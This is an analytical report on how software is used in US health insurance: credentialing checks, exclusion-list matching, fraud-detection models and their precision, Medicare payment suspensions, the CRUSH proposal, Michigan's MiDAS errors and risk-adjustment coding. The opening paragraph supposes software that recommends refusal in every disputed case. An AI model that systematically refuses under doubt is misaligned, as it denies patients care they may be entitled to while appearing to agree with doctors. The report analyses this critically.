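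Software can disagree with doctors no more often than they disagree with each other and still be biased against patients. Suppose two doctors disagree on 10% of files, and the software also disagrees with each of them on 10%. If each doctor is sometimes the stricter one, but the software recommends refusal in every disputed case, patients lose whenever there is doubt. The insurer can detect this by counting the software's refusals in disputed cases, even if nobody can settle which answer was right in any single case.

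## Checking clinicians' credentials

Software should be better suited to checking credentials than to judging medical necessity, because many credentials, such as a surgeon's Texas licence, can be checked against official registers. It is harder to tell whether two records describe the same person, or how much an old problem should count against a clinician.

### From application to monitoring

Under *Credentialing and Recredentialing* (2025), an internal policy of the large US insurer Humana, a surgeon normally applies through CAQH, an online service for credentialing applications. She gives her licence numbers, training and last five years of work, and signs a statement covering matters such as convictions, drug use and any loss of hospital privileges. Software can read her documents, fill in forms and spot a missing page. If the application needs correcting, only the surgeon, and not Humana's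 staff, can vouch for the new version.

Staff then check each credential with its primary source or another source that NCQA accepts. Patients can look up a doctor's certification on the American Board of Medical Specialties' public website, but Humana does not accept that site as proof. If software copied a certification from the site, the check would fail even if the information was correct.

The vendor Verifiable connects its software directly to primary sources. In a webinar hosted by NCQA, the company described CredAgent, an AI agent that works on many files at once. It passes a file to a specialist when the data need review or a result raises a concern, and again before the committee sees the file. To save time, an early version explained little of what it had done, but specialists asked to see which sources it had checked. Verifiable's head of product also worried that people stop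 reading when there is too much to read.

The third step is to look for sanctions and malpractice. Humana searches the federal exclusion list of people the HHS inspector general has barred from federal health programs. It also checks with the surgeon's malpractice insurer or the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database, for settlements in the past five years. Software can run these searches and flag possible matches, but a person still has to establish whether a match is the surgeon and what to conclude about her from a settlement.

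Humana's staff then sort the files. Files with certain problems, such as a recent restriction on a licence, go to the credentials committee, a group of clinicians from Humana's network that meets monthly and votes on them. Files that meet every criterion go to the medical director, who can approve them without the committee and may sign a single report that lists many of them.

According to NC Medicaid's *Credentialing Committee Public Meeting Minutes 05.27.2026* (2026), the medical director approved 511 clean or low-risk files, and the committee had last met only a week earlier. The figure in NC Medicaid's *Public Credentialing Committee Meeting Minutes 4.22.2026* (2026) was 485. At five minutes each, 511 files would take about 43 hours to review, more than a normal working week. A director who works faster than that has to rely on the staff's checks. Wrongful approvals are the main danger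 to patients in credentialing, so if software decides which files are clean, its worst mistakes will be in files the committee never discusses.

After the surgeon joins the network, Humana reviews new sanctions, licence restrictions and complaints within 30 days of their release, and it checks her credentials again at least every 36 months. Software is well suited to repeating thousands of searches, but people decide whether a new finding justifies removing her.

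### What NCQA requires, and what vendors say it requires

NCQA's tighter credentialing rules took effect in July 2025. MedTrainer, a vendor, reports that accredited organizations must now verify credentials within 120 days instead of 180, and companies with NCQA's narrower certification within 90 days instead of 120. Humana's policy also sets a 120-day limit, but only for licences, board certification and malpractice insurance. Under the policy, most other checks can be up to 180 days old when the committee decides, and proof of education never expires.

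NCQA's *2025 HPA Policy Updates* (2025) calls for organizations to review sanctions, exclusions and licence information across their whole network at least every 30 calendar days. They must report any findings to the credentialing committee or another peer-review body. NCQA's *Corrections, Clarifications and Policy Changes to the 2026 CR-PN Standards and Guidelines* (2026) added that organizations must monitor a clinician's licences in every state where she practises, even if she treats none of their members there. They had 90 days to comply. Verifiable's head of operations acknowledged in the webinar that changing an automated system to follow a new rule can feel slower than telling a team about it.

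None of these rules is about AI. NCQA's *Corrections, Clarifications and Policy Changes to the 2025 UM-CR-PN Standards and Guidelines* (2025) states that NCQA's standards "do not specifically address AI", though NCQA may consider an organization's use of AI when deciding on accreditation. Its example is that licensed professionals, not AI, must make any decision to deny care on medical grounds. It adds only that other activities requiring human decisions "may be an area for NCQA to consider".

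NCQA's proposals for 2027 do little to fill this gap. Under NCQA's *Public Comment Overview* (2025), health plans would have to define which uses of AI are allowed without a human in the loop. But the first year would focus on utilization management, case management and population health, and plans would earn points for submitting evidence regardless of what it contained. NCQA's *Overview of Proposed Updates to Health Plan Accreditation Standards* (2026) would require plans to be able to explain AI output in individual cases, but only in utilization management.

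Vendors' marketing is more definite. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 principles for evaluating AI in credentialing*, a page promoting a white paper, claims that NCQA standards require human oversight of red flags, sanctions reviews and final determinations. This is a reasonable reading, because the rules send problems to a committee of clinicians. NCQA's product lead also said in the webinar that humans will remain accountable for final decisions. But a person can be accountable for 500 decisions without reviewing each one before signing the list, and NCQA's statement on AI sets no minimum amount of human review for credentialing.

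A shorter deadline makes automation more attractive but not compulsory. MedTrainer tells customers that NCQA's standards match what technology can do, so the gap between manual and automated work "has to be closed". NCQA, however, explained in the webinar that it wanted committees to have fresher data when they decide, and it told organizations to judge software by their own policies and risk tolerance.

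Hospitals have more guidance on AI, but none of it is binding. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued recommendations in September 2025 with an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI. They cover AI policies, local validation and monitoring, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* notes that the guidance is voluntary and extends to operational tools, which seem to include credentialing software. HealthStream reports that the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification in 2026. The medical-staff profession's guide, NAMSS's *Ideal Credentialing Standards*, lists 13 criteria for checking a new applicant, with examples of red flags for each. It could serve as a checklist for testing whether software checks for the right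 things.

NCQA has also started using AI to check the organizations it accredits. NCQA's *2026 HPA Policy Updates* (2025) explains that the software finds evidence of compliance in submitted documents, which human surveyors then verify. It does not identify problems or produce scores. This is cautious, but surveyors could still come to rely on the software and look less carefully for missing evidence. NCQA's 2026 proposals would also replace committee minutes with a charter or a description of the process as evidence for its credentialing committee standard. This would save paperwork, but a charter only shows how a committee is supposed to work and, unlike minutes, can't show whether it discussed any clinicians.

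### A match on the exclusion list

Suppose a surgeon named Maria Garcia applies, and the software finds that name on the federal exclusion list. In this hypothetical example, 300 clinicians have that name, one of them is on the list, and all 300 are equally likely to apply. Based on the name alone, the chance that the applicant is the excluded clinician is 1 in 300.

If the birth years also match, the chance that the clinician is the excluded woman is still only about 12%. This assumes that birth years are spread evenly over 40 years, so seven or eight of the other 299 would share her birth year. If the full birth dates match, the chance rises to about 98%, because a coincidence is unlikely with about 14,600 possible dates.

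Even 98% is a poor basis for refusing someone when a better check exists. The reviewer needs a number unique to that person, such as a Social Security number or a National Provider Identifier (NPI), which identifies a clinician in US billing.

| Identifier | If it matches | If it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Weak evidence, especially for a common name | Doesn't clear her, since she may have changed her name |
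| State or specialty | Weak evidence | Doesn't clear her, since clinicians move and retrain |
| Date of birth | Strong evidence together with the name | Probably someone else, unless one record has a typing error |
| NPI or Social Security number | Almost certainly the same person | Almost certainly someone else |

The last row assumes that the NPI on the application is the applicant's. An excluded surgeon could enter another Maria Garcia's NPI, so the reviewer should look it up in an official source. If the list entry has no NPI, she can ask the applicant for documents or ask the inspector general's office who the entry refers to.

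If the reviewer wrongly clears an excluded surgeon, the insurer sends patients to someone the government has barred from its health programs, perhaps for harming patients. The next monthly search can catch the mistake, but only if the software shows the match again. If the software shows every match again and a network has 100 clinicians who share a name with someone on the list, reviewers will see 1,200 false matches a year and will probably stop looking closely.

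A better design records that this surgeon is not the person in this entry. If the software instead ignores every Maria Garcia on the list, it will also ignore a new entry that does refer to the surgeon.

If the reviewer wrongly confirms the match, the surgeon loses her place in the network and has few ways to get it back. Humana treats exclusion as an administrative failure, so the denial is final and she cannot request reconsideration. The committee can also have these files handled another way, so her peers may never discuss her case. Humana's process therefore gives her less chance to challenge a mistake about her identity than it would give her over a restricted licence. The process makes sense only when the person really is excluded, because then there is nothing to weigh.

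Humana's policy gives her some protection by letting her report an error and correct wrong information. If her application conflicts with what Humana finds elsewhere, the insurer should tell her within seven days, and she has 14 business days to respond. An insurer would prevent most mistakes of this kind by emailing her before refusing her.

Humana's system records who verified each item, the source and the date. For a name match, this would show that someone searched the list, but not why they decided that the entry was or wasn't the surgeon. The reviewer should also record which entry came up, which identifiers she compared, where she got them and what she concluded. An auditor can repeat the check from a note like "NPI differs, birth dates 11 years apart, both confirmed with official sources", but not from "Not our applicant".

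### Where judgement is needed

Software can check a licence number and find restrictions on a current licence, but sometimes a person has to decide whether the licence is good enough. Humana's policy lists some restrictions that count against a clinician, such as needing a second person in the room during examinations, but the list ends with "any other serious restriction or limitation", and deciding what is serious takes human judgement.

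Checking gaps in work history also takes both arithmetic and judgement. Humana wants an explanation for any gap longer than six months, in writing if it exceeds a year. Suppose the surgeon has an eight-month gap and says that she was caring for her father. Software can calculate the gap and confirm that she explained it, but not that the explanation is true. It might flag that the gap began the week she gave up her privileges at a hospital. Humana also counts it against clinicians if they gave up privileges while under investigation, so the reviewer would have a reason to call the hospital. Since Humana accepts a spoken explanation for an eight-month gap, somebody has to write down what she said.

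Assessing an old malpractice settlement seems to need even more judgement, because the surgeon may have made a serious mistake or her insurer may have paid to avoid the cost of a trial. Yet Humana judges claims history by "uniformly applied business standards". If a clinician doesn't meet them, Humana denies her on administrative grounds and she cannot ask for reconsideration. By contrast, a clinician convicted of a non-violent felony can ask the committee to reconsider and try to show that she poses no continuing concern, unless the conviction has also put her on the exclusion list.

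A fixed rule treats all applicants alike, which is useful because committee members are clinicians in the same network and may be an applicant's friends or competitors. But the people who wrote the rule didn't know the facts of an applicant's case, and having software apply it makes the process faster without improving the standard. A committee could still use the rule to decide which settlements deserve attention, then read about those before refusing anyone.

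### How accurate is credentialing software?

In *Building a Smarter Future*, Dave (2025), Verifiable's senior vice president of operations, claims an error rate below 0.5% and a turnaround of about one day. She credits the result to specialists working with the software, so it doesn't measure the software alone. She cites no independent test, and she doesn't define an error or say how many files the company checked, who checked them or how.

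The missing definition makes a large difference. If 0.5% of files contain an error, a program that approves 500 files a week approves two or three with errors. But if 0.5% of individual items are wrong and each file has 30 items, about 14% of files contain at least one error (1 − 0.995³⁰), assuming errors are independent.

Excluded clinicians are rare, so a credential-checking service could miss all of them and still have a low error rate. Insurers should therefore ask for the service's precision and recall on exclusion checks.

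Verifiable's webinar demonstration focused on speed. One of its specialists spent about an hour on ten files and completed nine, because the other lacked information. The company said CredAgent could move ten files to the next stage in under ten minutes, after which people would still have to review them. The company did not compare how many mistakes the specialist and CredAgent made. Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina, the insurer that took part, had not yet switched to the new system, so it had no results to report.

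Insurers' own audits may also miss improper changes to credentialing records. Humana audits its verifiers every week, but its annual audit of these changes samples 5% of them or 50, whichever is less. If all 50 changes in a sample are proper, up to about 6% of all changes could still be improper.

An insurer could test a vendor's software more directly with invented files for clinicians who are on the exclusion list, some with a former name, a misspelling or a missing NPI. If the software flagged every file in a set of 200, the insurer could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than about 1.5% of similar cases. Adding files for clinicians with the same names who aren't on the list would show how often it flags the wrong person.

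## Detecting fraud in claims and billing

Insurers have no register of fraudulent bills to check claims against, as they do for surgeons' licences. A false bill is fraud only if the biller knew it was false or was reckless about it, and claims data don't record what the biller knew. Fraud is also rare, so even a good model can be wrong about most of the claims it flags. CMS can still stop a clinic's payments long before a court decides whether there was fraud.

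### From an anomaly to a finding

Take the physiotherapy clinic whose monthly sessions jumped from 400 to 1,500. Its case could pass through four stages.

| Stage | What it means | Who moves the case there |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | The clinic's billing differs from its own past or from similar clinics | Software |
| Lead | The difference seems worth investigating | An analyst or investigator at CMS, an insurer or a Medicare audit contractor |
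| Credible allegation of fraud | The evidence is reliable enough to suspend payments | CMS for Medicare, a state agency for Medicaid |
| Finding of fraud | The clinic knowingly or recklessly billed for something it was not owed | Usually a judge or jury |

An anomaly often has an innocent cause. In *Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Review*, Park and Brociner (2026) note that the clinic may have started a new service or taken on therapists from elsewhere, a new billing code may have replaced an old one, or the insurer may see only part of the clinic's business. Both work for Falcon Health, a company that builds fraud-review software. They argue that claims alone rarely establish intent, so somebody has to call the clinic or read its records.

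The third stage doesn't require proof of fraud. Under Medicare's rule on payment suspensions (42 CFR 405.370), an allegation can come from any source, including "claims data mining", and it is credible if it has "indicia of reliability". An allegation can therefore come from a fraud model's output. CMS has to consult the HHS inspector general before it suspends payments for suspected fraud.

Investigators can refer the case to the Department of Justice, which decides whether to prosecute or sue. A case can also start without CMS. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, 2022) explains that a whistleblower, such as the clinic's bookkeeper, can file a civil case under the False Claims Act, and the department can choose to support it. Many cases end in a settlement, which may not settle whether there was fraud.

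### How detection works

The simplest tool is a claim edit, a fixed rule that software applies to every bill. An edit might reject a session dated after the patient's death. Edits catch only problems that someone anticipated, but they are easy to explain and check. Edits also produce determinations, since a claim that fails one can go unpaid without anyone looking at it.

A rule can also convert billing into a quantity with a physical limit, such as hours of work. Park and Brociner describe a study by Fang and Gong that did this with doctors' Medicare bills and found about 2,300 doctors who billed for more than 100 hours a week. That is a good reason to investigate, though some may have billed for work their staff did.

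Outlier models look for providers whose billing is unusual, without needing examples of fraud. Park and Brociner separate two kinds of change in a provider's own billing by writing the amount billed for each procedure as

y = s × p

where s is the provider's total billing and p is that procedure's share of it. If the clinic's total triples and the shares stay the same, it has grown. If the total stays the same but the shares change, it is doing different work, or at least billing for it. They measure the second kind of change by adding up the changes in every share and halving the result. A clinic that goes from 80% exercise sessions and 20% manual therapy to half of each scores 0.3. They call anything up to 0.1 stable.

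Developers train supervised models on the billing records of providers who were caught committing fraud, along with everyone else's, so that the models learn what distinguishes the two groups. These models can find combinations of billing patterns that nobody would have written into a rule, but they mostly learn to detect the kinds of fraud that investigators already catch.

Network analysis examines relationships that a review of each clinic by itself can miss. Two clinics might each bill plausible amounts but share an owner, an address and 200 patients, all referred by the same doctor. In a small town, though, honest clinics also share patients and get most of their referrals from one doctor.

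CMS's Fraud Prevention System combines outlier models with edits. According to CMS's *Crushing Fraud*, its annual report for 2025, the system has hundreds of models that monitor unusual billing, and its edits deny some claims automatically. The report also gives these totals for the year:

| CMS's work against Medicare fraud, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Providers and suppliers investigated for potential fraud | 7,701 |
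| Payment suspensions imposed | 537 |
| Money on hold at the end of the year | $5.7 billion |
| Providers and suppliers whose billing rights CMS revoked | 5,586 |
| Referrals that law enforcement accepted | 372 |

These figures cover all of CMS's fraud work, so they can't show how often the Fraud Prevention System is right. The $5.7 billion may include money from suspensions that began before 2025. Revocations outnumber suspensions ten to one partly because CMS can revoke billing rights for reasons other than fraud, such as failing to report a change of address. HHS describes the 372 referrals as the number sent to law enforcement, not the number accepted. If 372 is instead the number accepted, CMS probably sent more.

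### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 |
| Passed | 1,000 | 940,500 |

Of the 58,500 flagged claims, only 9,000 are fraudulent, so precision is about 15%. The software treats 95% of honest claims correctly, but there are 99 times as many of them, so the 5% it gets wrong outnumber the fraud it finds. In general,

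precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of honest claims that the software flags.

If the insurer cuts f, the share of honest claims it flags, from 5% to 1% without losing any recall, there are 9,900 false positives and precision rises to about 48%. Reaching 90% precision would require flagging only about one honest claim in 1,000. In practice, a stricter threshold would also miss more fraud.

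A flag that is right 15% of the time is useful because a flagged claim is 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random, but it isn't a reason to refuse payment. Suppose investigators review all 58,500 flagged claims, correctly clearing 90% of the honest ones and keeping 90% of the fraudulent ones. They are left with 8,100 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so 38% of the remaining claims are honest even after the review.

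### Why research results are hard to trust

Researchers who train or test a fraud model need to know which providers committed fraud. Many use the federal exclusion list because it is public and names individuals, but it is a poor record of who committed fraud. Most undetected fraud is missing from it, and Park and Brociner point out that it also includes people listed for licensing and other problems unrelated to fraud.

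Fraudulent providers who are missing from the list can make a good model look bad. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 providers are committing fraud, but only 100 of them are on the list. A model flags 500 providers, of whom 400 are committing fraud and 40 are listed. Its true precision is 80%, but a researcher who relies on the list will report 8%. If the researcher also trains the model on the list, the training data will label the other 900 fraudulent providers as honest, and the model will learn to treat their behaviour as honest.

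The list can also make a bad model look good. If investigators have mostly pursued small clinics selling medical equipment, a model can score well against the list by flagging small equipment sellers, even if it misses fraud by hospitals.

Known offenders are so rare that researchers often rebalance their data to give a model enough examples to learn from. Testing the model on rebalanced data, however, can overstate its precision. On a test set with equal numbers of honest and fraudulent claims, the software in the base-rate example would have a precision of about 95% instead of 15%.

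### Studies with an outside check

Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu avoided the training problem by not using labels. They combined three outlier models to rank hospitals using 11.2 million Medicare claims from 2017. The first model detected hospitals that cost more than expected from their patients' medical histories, the second detected rare patterns of diagnosis codes, and the third detected billing that differed from that of similar hospitals. They then searched thousands of Justice Department press releases about fraud for the hospitals' names.

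Only about 1 in 20 hospitals nationwide appeared in the press releases, but 21 of the 50 most suspicious hospitals (42%) did, about eight times the rate expected from picking hospitals at random. The other 29 aren't necessarily false positives, because the department has limited staff and pursues only some cases. Shekhar and colleagues therefore describe the overlap as a lower bound on the fraud they detected.

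This is encouraging evidence that the ranking would help auditors decide where to look first. But 42% is not strictly a lower bound on precision, because the software might flag a hospital for unusual diagnosis codes when the press release is about alleged kickbacks. The result also provides little evidence about recall. If 1 in 20 of the 7,661 providers in the data were named, the top 50 included only about 5% of the roughly 380 named providers.

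Park and Brociner built their newer system from ten quarters of Medicare data ending in mid-2026. They designed it without the exclusion list or CMS's list of revoked providers, and compared their results with those lists only after finalizing the scores. They treat this comparison as a secondary check, not as evidence of fraud. One of their headline results, a recall of 44.4%, measures how well the software predicts which procedures a provider performs, not how much fraud it finds.

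The study's most useful result may be how much the ranking changes. From one quarter to the next, the correlation between providers' ranks was only about 0.25, where 1 would mean that the order stayed the same. Some movement is expected from a system that looks for recent changes. But about 414,000 providers qualified for ranking, while CMS investigated 7,701 in all of 2025, so in practice only those near the top would get any attention. A provider's chance of being investigated could therefore depend heavily on which quarter the investigators looked at.

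CMS tested the market in 2025 by inviting companies and universities to find suspicious patterns in real Medicare claims. CMS's *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition* (2026) describes 259 entries. The ten finalists received claims from 2022 to 2024 for a random 5% of Medicare patients, covering hospices, medical equipment and services such as doctors' visits. They found seven kinds of suspicious behaviour, most often billing for unnecessary services.

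The winner, the actuarial firm Milliman, reported that the 0.5% of providers with the most anomalous billing had received $870 million. Multiplying this by 20 to cover all patients gave $17.4 billion in "potential financial exposure". That figure is the total paid to those providers, and nobody has established how much of it was improper. CMS valued Milliman's method of weighting risk scores by money. The weighting helps investigators prioritize, but it also moves large, honest providers up the list.

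A clinic with 40 Medicare patients has about two in the 5% sample, so one expensive patient can make it look extreme. If a model picks out providers partly because chance inflated their figures, multiplying those figures by 20 to estimate the full total will overstate it.

Milliman said that its model independently identified providers under Justice Department investigation, but CMS's summary gives neither the number of providers identified nor a false positive rate. CMS chose the finalists on five equally weighted criteria, which included innovation, explainability and clarity but not accuracy on known cases. The competition is good evidence that many firms can produce a ranked list with reasons attached, but not that the lists are accurate.

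### Suspending payments before a finding

A payment suspension is the hardest of these decisions to justify, because it rests on an allegation. CMS acts early because it often can't get the money back later. Under the older approach, which officials call "pay and chase", Medicare paid a claim and then investigated, and by then the money was sometimes spent and the clinic gone. CMS collected $371 million in 2025 through reviews after payment, far less than the $5.7 billion it was holding.

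Providers object that they can run out of money while they wait, because a nursing home has to pay its nurses every two weeks even when Medicare isn't paying its bills. The industry's trade association wants providers acting in good faith to have a timely way to correct errors and resolve payment problems, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Homes Face Enrollment Hurdles, Tighter Deadlines Under CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026). Home-care providers asked CMS to reserve the word "fraud" for intentional misconduct, as Home Health Care News' *CMS Releases CRUSH Proposed Rule Following Home-Based Care Advocacy* (2026) reports.

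Both sides have a point, and which one should win depends on how strong the evidence is. Suspending payments does more good than harm if

p × M > (1 − p) × H

where p is the probability that the clinic is committing fraud, M is the money the government would otherwise never recover, and H is the harm to the clinic and its patients if it is honest.

Suppose a clinic bills Medicare $200,000 a month and an investigation takes six months. If the clinic is fraudulent and CMS keeps paying, the government would recover only a quarter of the $1.2 million and lose $900,000. If the clinic is honest and CMS suspends payments, it eventually gets its money, but six months without income costs the clinic and its patients $600,000. CMS should suspend payments only if the probability of fraud is above 40%. If the figures in the base-rate example also applied to clinics, a flag that is right 15% of the time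 would not justify a suspension, but a flag that survived the investigators' review would, because those are right 62% of the time.

CMS doesn't bear the harm that a payment suspension does to a clinic, so it may suspend too readily. The rules give the clinic limited protection. It can send CMS a written rebuttal but has no formal right to appeal the suspension. CMS must reconsider every 180 days whether there is good cause to end the suspension, but a suspension for suspected fraud can last more than 18 months if the case has gone to law enforcement.

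The best evidence on how suspensions turn out comes from the Fraud Defense Operations Center, a team of analysts, investigators, lawyers and law enforcement officers that CMS formed in March 2025. Its work led to the suspension of over $1.8 billion in payments to 249 providers and suppliers that year, an average of about $7 million each. CMS later revoked the billing rights of 127 of them, or 51%. CMS gives no outcome for the other 122, some of whom may still have been under investigation. Revocation is also CMS's own decision and not a finding of fraud, so the 51% doesn't show how often the suspensions were justified. CMS's *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare* (2026) still counts the whole $1.8 billion as "taxpayer savings", though CMS will owe some of that money to these providers if any of them are cleared.

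CMS can often reduce the harm without acting more slowly. It can suspend only part of a clinic's payments, such as those for the suspect service. It also wrote to providers with unusually high bills for skin substitutes (products for treating wounds), and reports that suspect claims fell substantially. A letter does little harm to an honest clinic, but it also alerts a dishonest one, which could then leave with the money.

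### CRUSH

CMS wants to act on fraud allegations more widely. In February 2026, it asked the public how to strengthen its powers, including which kinds of analytics work best and whether private Medicare Advantage plans should suspend payments as traditional Medicare does. It called the initiative Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare (CRUSH). After receiving more than 560 comments, CMS issued a proposed rule on November 16, 2026. The changes are not final, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

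The proposal would make it easier for suspicion of fraud in one program to spread to others. A state generally has to suspend a provider's Medicaid payments when there is a credible allegation of fraud. According to Legal 500's *CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule Builds On New Exclusion And Enrollment Authorities* (2026), states could rely on CMS's judgment that an allegation is credible without verifying it again. Medicare Advantage plans would have to start reporting any suspension based on such an allegation in 2028, and CMS would share anonymized reports with other plans.

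This would help against a fraudster who moves from one program to the next. It could also make one piece of evidence look like several. If CMS suspends the physiotherapy clinic because of a billing spike, and the state and a private plan follow, the clinic has three suspensions, all based on the same spike. An investigator who counts them as independent will greatly overestimate the likelihood of fraud, and so will a model trained on past suspensions.

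Other parts of the proposal would let CMS go straight from an anomaly to a determination. CMS could deny or revoke a provider's Medicare enrolment for operating in an area with an excessive number of providers. It gives the example of 18 home health agencies in one building in Columbus, Ohio, but acknowledges that such a pattern doesn't automatically mean fraud. For several other grounds, including late reporting of changes, CMS would no longer have to consider how serious the violation was or whether the provider had a history of violations. CMS says it won't revoke the enrolment of everyone who files late, but a clinic that forgets to report a new billing agent within 30 days would have to rely on that assurance. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026) warns clients that paperwork errors, as well as fraud, could lead to scrutiny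 or demands for repayment.

CMS estimates that its CRUSH rule would save nearly $90 billion over ten years. It also claims that its Medicare program integrity work saved $41.9 billion in fiscal 2025, up from $26.3 billion the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *CMS' CRUSH Rule to Boost Provider Screening, Fraud Reporting* (2026). These estimates don't show how much this work costs honest providers.

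### What happened in Michigan

The clearest measurement of how automated fraud detection can go wrong comes from unemployment insurance. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared benefit claims with employers' records. Until August 2015, MiDAS could determine by itself that someone had committed fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

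People who later sued described two flaws in the system. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, and so to have hidden income while claiming. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a failure to respond as grounds for finding fraud.

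The state eventually went back over its determinations. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, published the results in 2018:

| Who made the fraud determination | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The software alone wrongly accused about 34,000 people of fraud. When staff took part, the error rate was roughly half as high, but staff and software together still wrongly accused about 10,000 people. Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random and staff may have received different kinds of cases. The figures cover only people accused of fraud, so they don't show how much fraud was missed with or without staff.

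MiDAS issued findings and penalties, whereas CMS suspends Medicare payments while it investigates, though this difference matters little to a clinic that closes during a suspension. Michigan's error rates are known only because the state reopened the cases. CMS could provide comparable figures by publishing how many of each year's suspensions ended with the provider cleared, and how long those providers waited for their money.

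## Risk scores for providers and patients

A risk score can sort or price thousands of clinics or patients at once, while a fraud investigation concerns one clinic. People choose what the score predicts and set the cutoff before anyone reviews an individual case.

### Targets, inputs and thresholds

A risk score's target is the outcome it predicts, its inputs are the facts it uses, and its threshold is the score above which a case gets different treatment.

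| Score | Target | Main inputs | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare screening level | Fraud by a provider | Type of provider, past sanctions | How thoroughly Medicare checks the provider before it can bill |
| Medicare Advantage risk score | Cost of a patient's care | Age, sex, diagnoses | How much Medicare pays the patient's insurer |
| Care-management score | Often next year's spending | Past claims | Whether a nurse phones the patient |

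The Medicare Advantage score has no threshold, because the payment rises with every increase in the score. When a score does have a threshold, setting it can amount to making a single determination for many people. For example, if software pays every claim that scores below the threshold, whoever set the threshold has in effect approved all of those claims.

Evidence often has little to do with where the line goes. Suppose an insurer scores 10,000 claims, of which 500 are improper, and its staff can review 500. (The figures are invented.)

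| Score | Claims | Improper claims |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| 80 to 89 | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| 70 to 79 | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| Below 70 | 9,000 | 190 (2%) |

The insurer sets the threshold at 80 because that flags 500 claims, the number its staff can review. Even perfect reviewers would find only 210 of the 500 improper claims. If a review costs $100 and catching an improper claim saves $2,000, a review is worthwhile if the claim has more than a 5% chance of being improper. Reviewing the claims that score in the 70s would cost $50,000 and save up to $200,000, but the insurer pays them without review because it has no staff available.

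If three of the insurer's five reviewers leave, the threshold rises to 90. A claim that scores 85 now goes through, though it is as suspicious as it was the month before. Calling it "low risk" would be misleading.

### Screening levels for providers

Under 42 CFR 424.518, Medicare screens every provider that applies to enrol at one of three levels. A physician usually gets the limited level, which includes licence and database checks. A physiotherapy clinic gets the moderate level, which adds a site visit. A new medical equipment supplier gets the high level, which also requires fingerprints and criminal background checks for anyone who owns 5% or more of the business.

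This score is crude because honest and dishonest physiotherapists start at the same level. A provider's record can also raise its level. For example, a payment suspension in the past ten years moves a clinic to the high level, apparently even if CMS later cleared the clinic. A mistake does fairly little harm, though, because a high level leads to more checks, not a refusal.

CMS also targets providers by location. After reports of hospice fraud in Arizona, California, Nevada and Texas, it put new hospices there under enhanced oversight and reviewed more claims from existing ones before paying. By December 2025 it had reviewed 817 hospices and revoked the enrolment of 181 (22%), according to HHS. In a separate project, CMS made unannounced visits to every Medicare hospice, then revoked the enrolment of 48 and deactivated the billing privileges of another 478. Visiting every hospice is expensive,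 but it can reveal problems at hospices that would have had low risk scores. HHS doesn't break down the results by state, so its figures don't show how well the targeting worked.

There is much less information about predictive scoring. ExecutiveGov reports that Brandt, the CMS chief operating officer, described an algorithm that flags "potentially high-risk applicants" for internal monitoring. Its report doesn't explain what they were applying for or what the algorithm predicts.

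Under the CRUSH proposal, CMS could refuse or revoke a provider's enrolment if it decided that an owner, manager or director posed an undue risk of fraud, according to National Law Review's *Proposed CMS “CRUSH” Rule* (2026). If CMS relied on a predictive score for that decision, the score would determine who may bill Medicare as well as who gets a site visit. The score would also be hard to contest, because it is harder for an owner to prove that he won't commit fraud than for a surgeon to prove that she isn't the person of the same name on the exclusion list.

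### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Medicare uses a risk adjustment model to set payments to Medicare Advantage insurers. The model groups diagnosis codes into categories of conditions, and each category adds a fixed amount to the patient's score. Diagnoses from one year determine the next year's payment.

Suppose Medicare pays $1,000 a month for a patient with a score of 1.0. A woman of 72 gets 0.4 for her age and sex and 0.2 for diabetes, so her insurer receives $600 a month. If the insurer adds a code for kidney disease worth 0.3, it receives $900, or $3,600 more over the year. (The real amounts vary by condition and county.)

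AI can find such codes by searching patients' charts for diagnoses, drugs and lab results that point to a condition. It has to distinguish a stroke the patient had last week from one ten years ago, or from one the patient's mother had. People and existing software already make these mistakes. The HHS inspector general sampled 97 patients whose acute stroke codes had no matching hospital record and found that the medical records supported none of the codes, according to Mondaq's *OIG Focuses On Prevention In New Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Report*. The inspector general estimated $462 million in potential overpayments for such codes in 2021.

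An insurer can be overpaid even if its software never proposes a wrong code. Suppose 500 patients' files lack a kidney disease code they should have, and another 500 have one that their charts don't support. The errors cancel out, so the total payment is right. If the insurer searches only for missing codes, it correctly adds 500 and is overpaid by $1.8 million a year. A coder who checks every proposed code would find nothing wrong, because the unsupported codes are in files that the search never examined.

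This has happened without AI. National Law Review's *Four Is A Trend* reports that one national insurer paid $117.7 million this year to settle allegations that its chart review added codes but did not delete unsupported ones. A settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but the financial incentive to review charts this way is clear.

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, projected that differences in coding would lead Medicare to overpay these insurers by $40 billion in 2025, according to RISE's *Regulatory roundup*. CMS cites a federal estimate of about $17 billion a year for unsupported diagnoses. The estimates measure different things, but the gap suggests that much of the extra money pays for diagnoses that the charts support, and chart audits can't recover that money.

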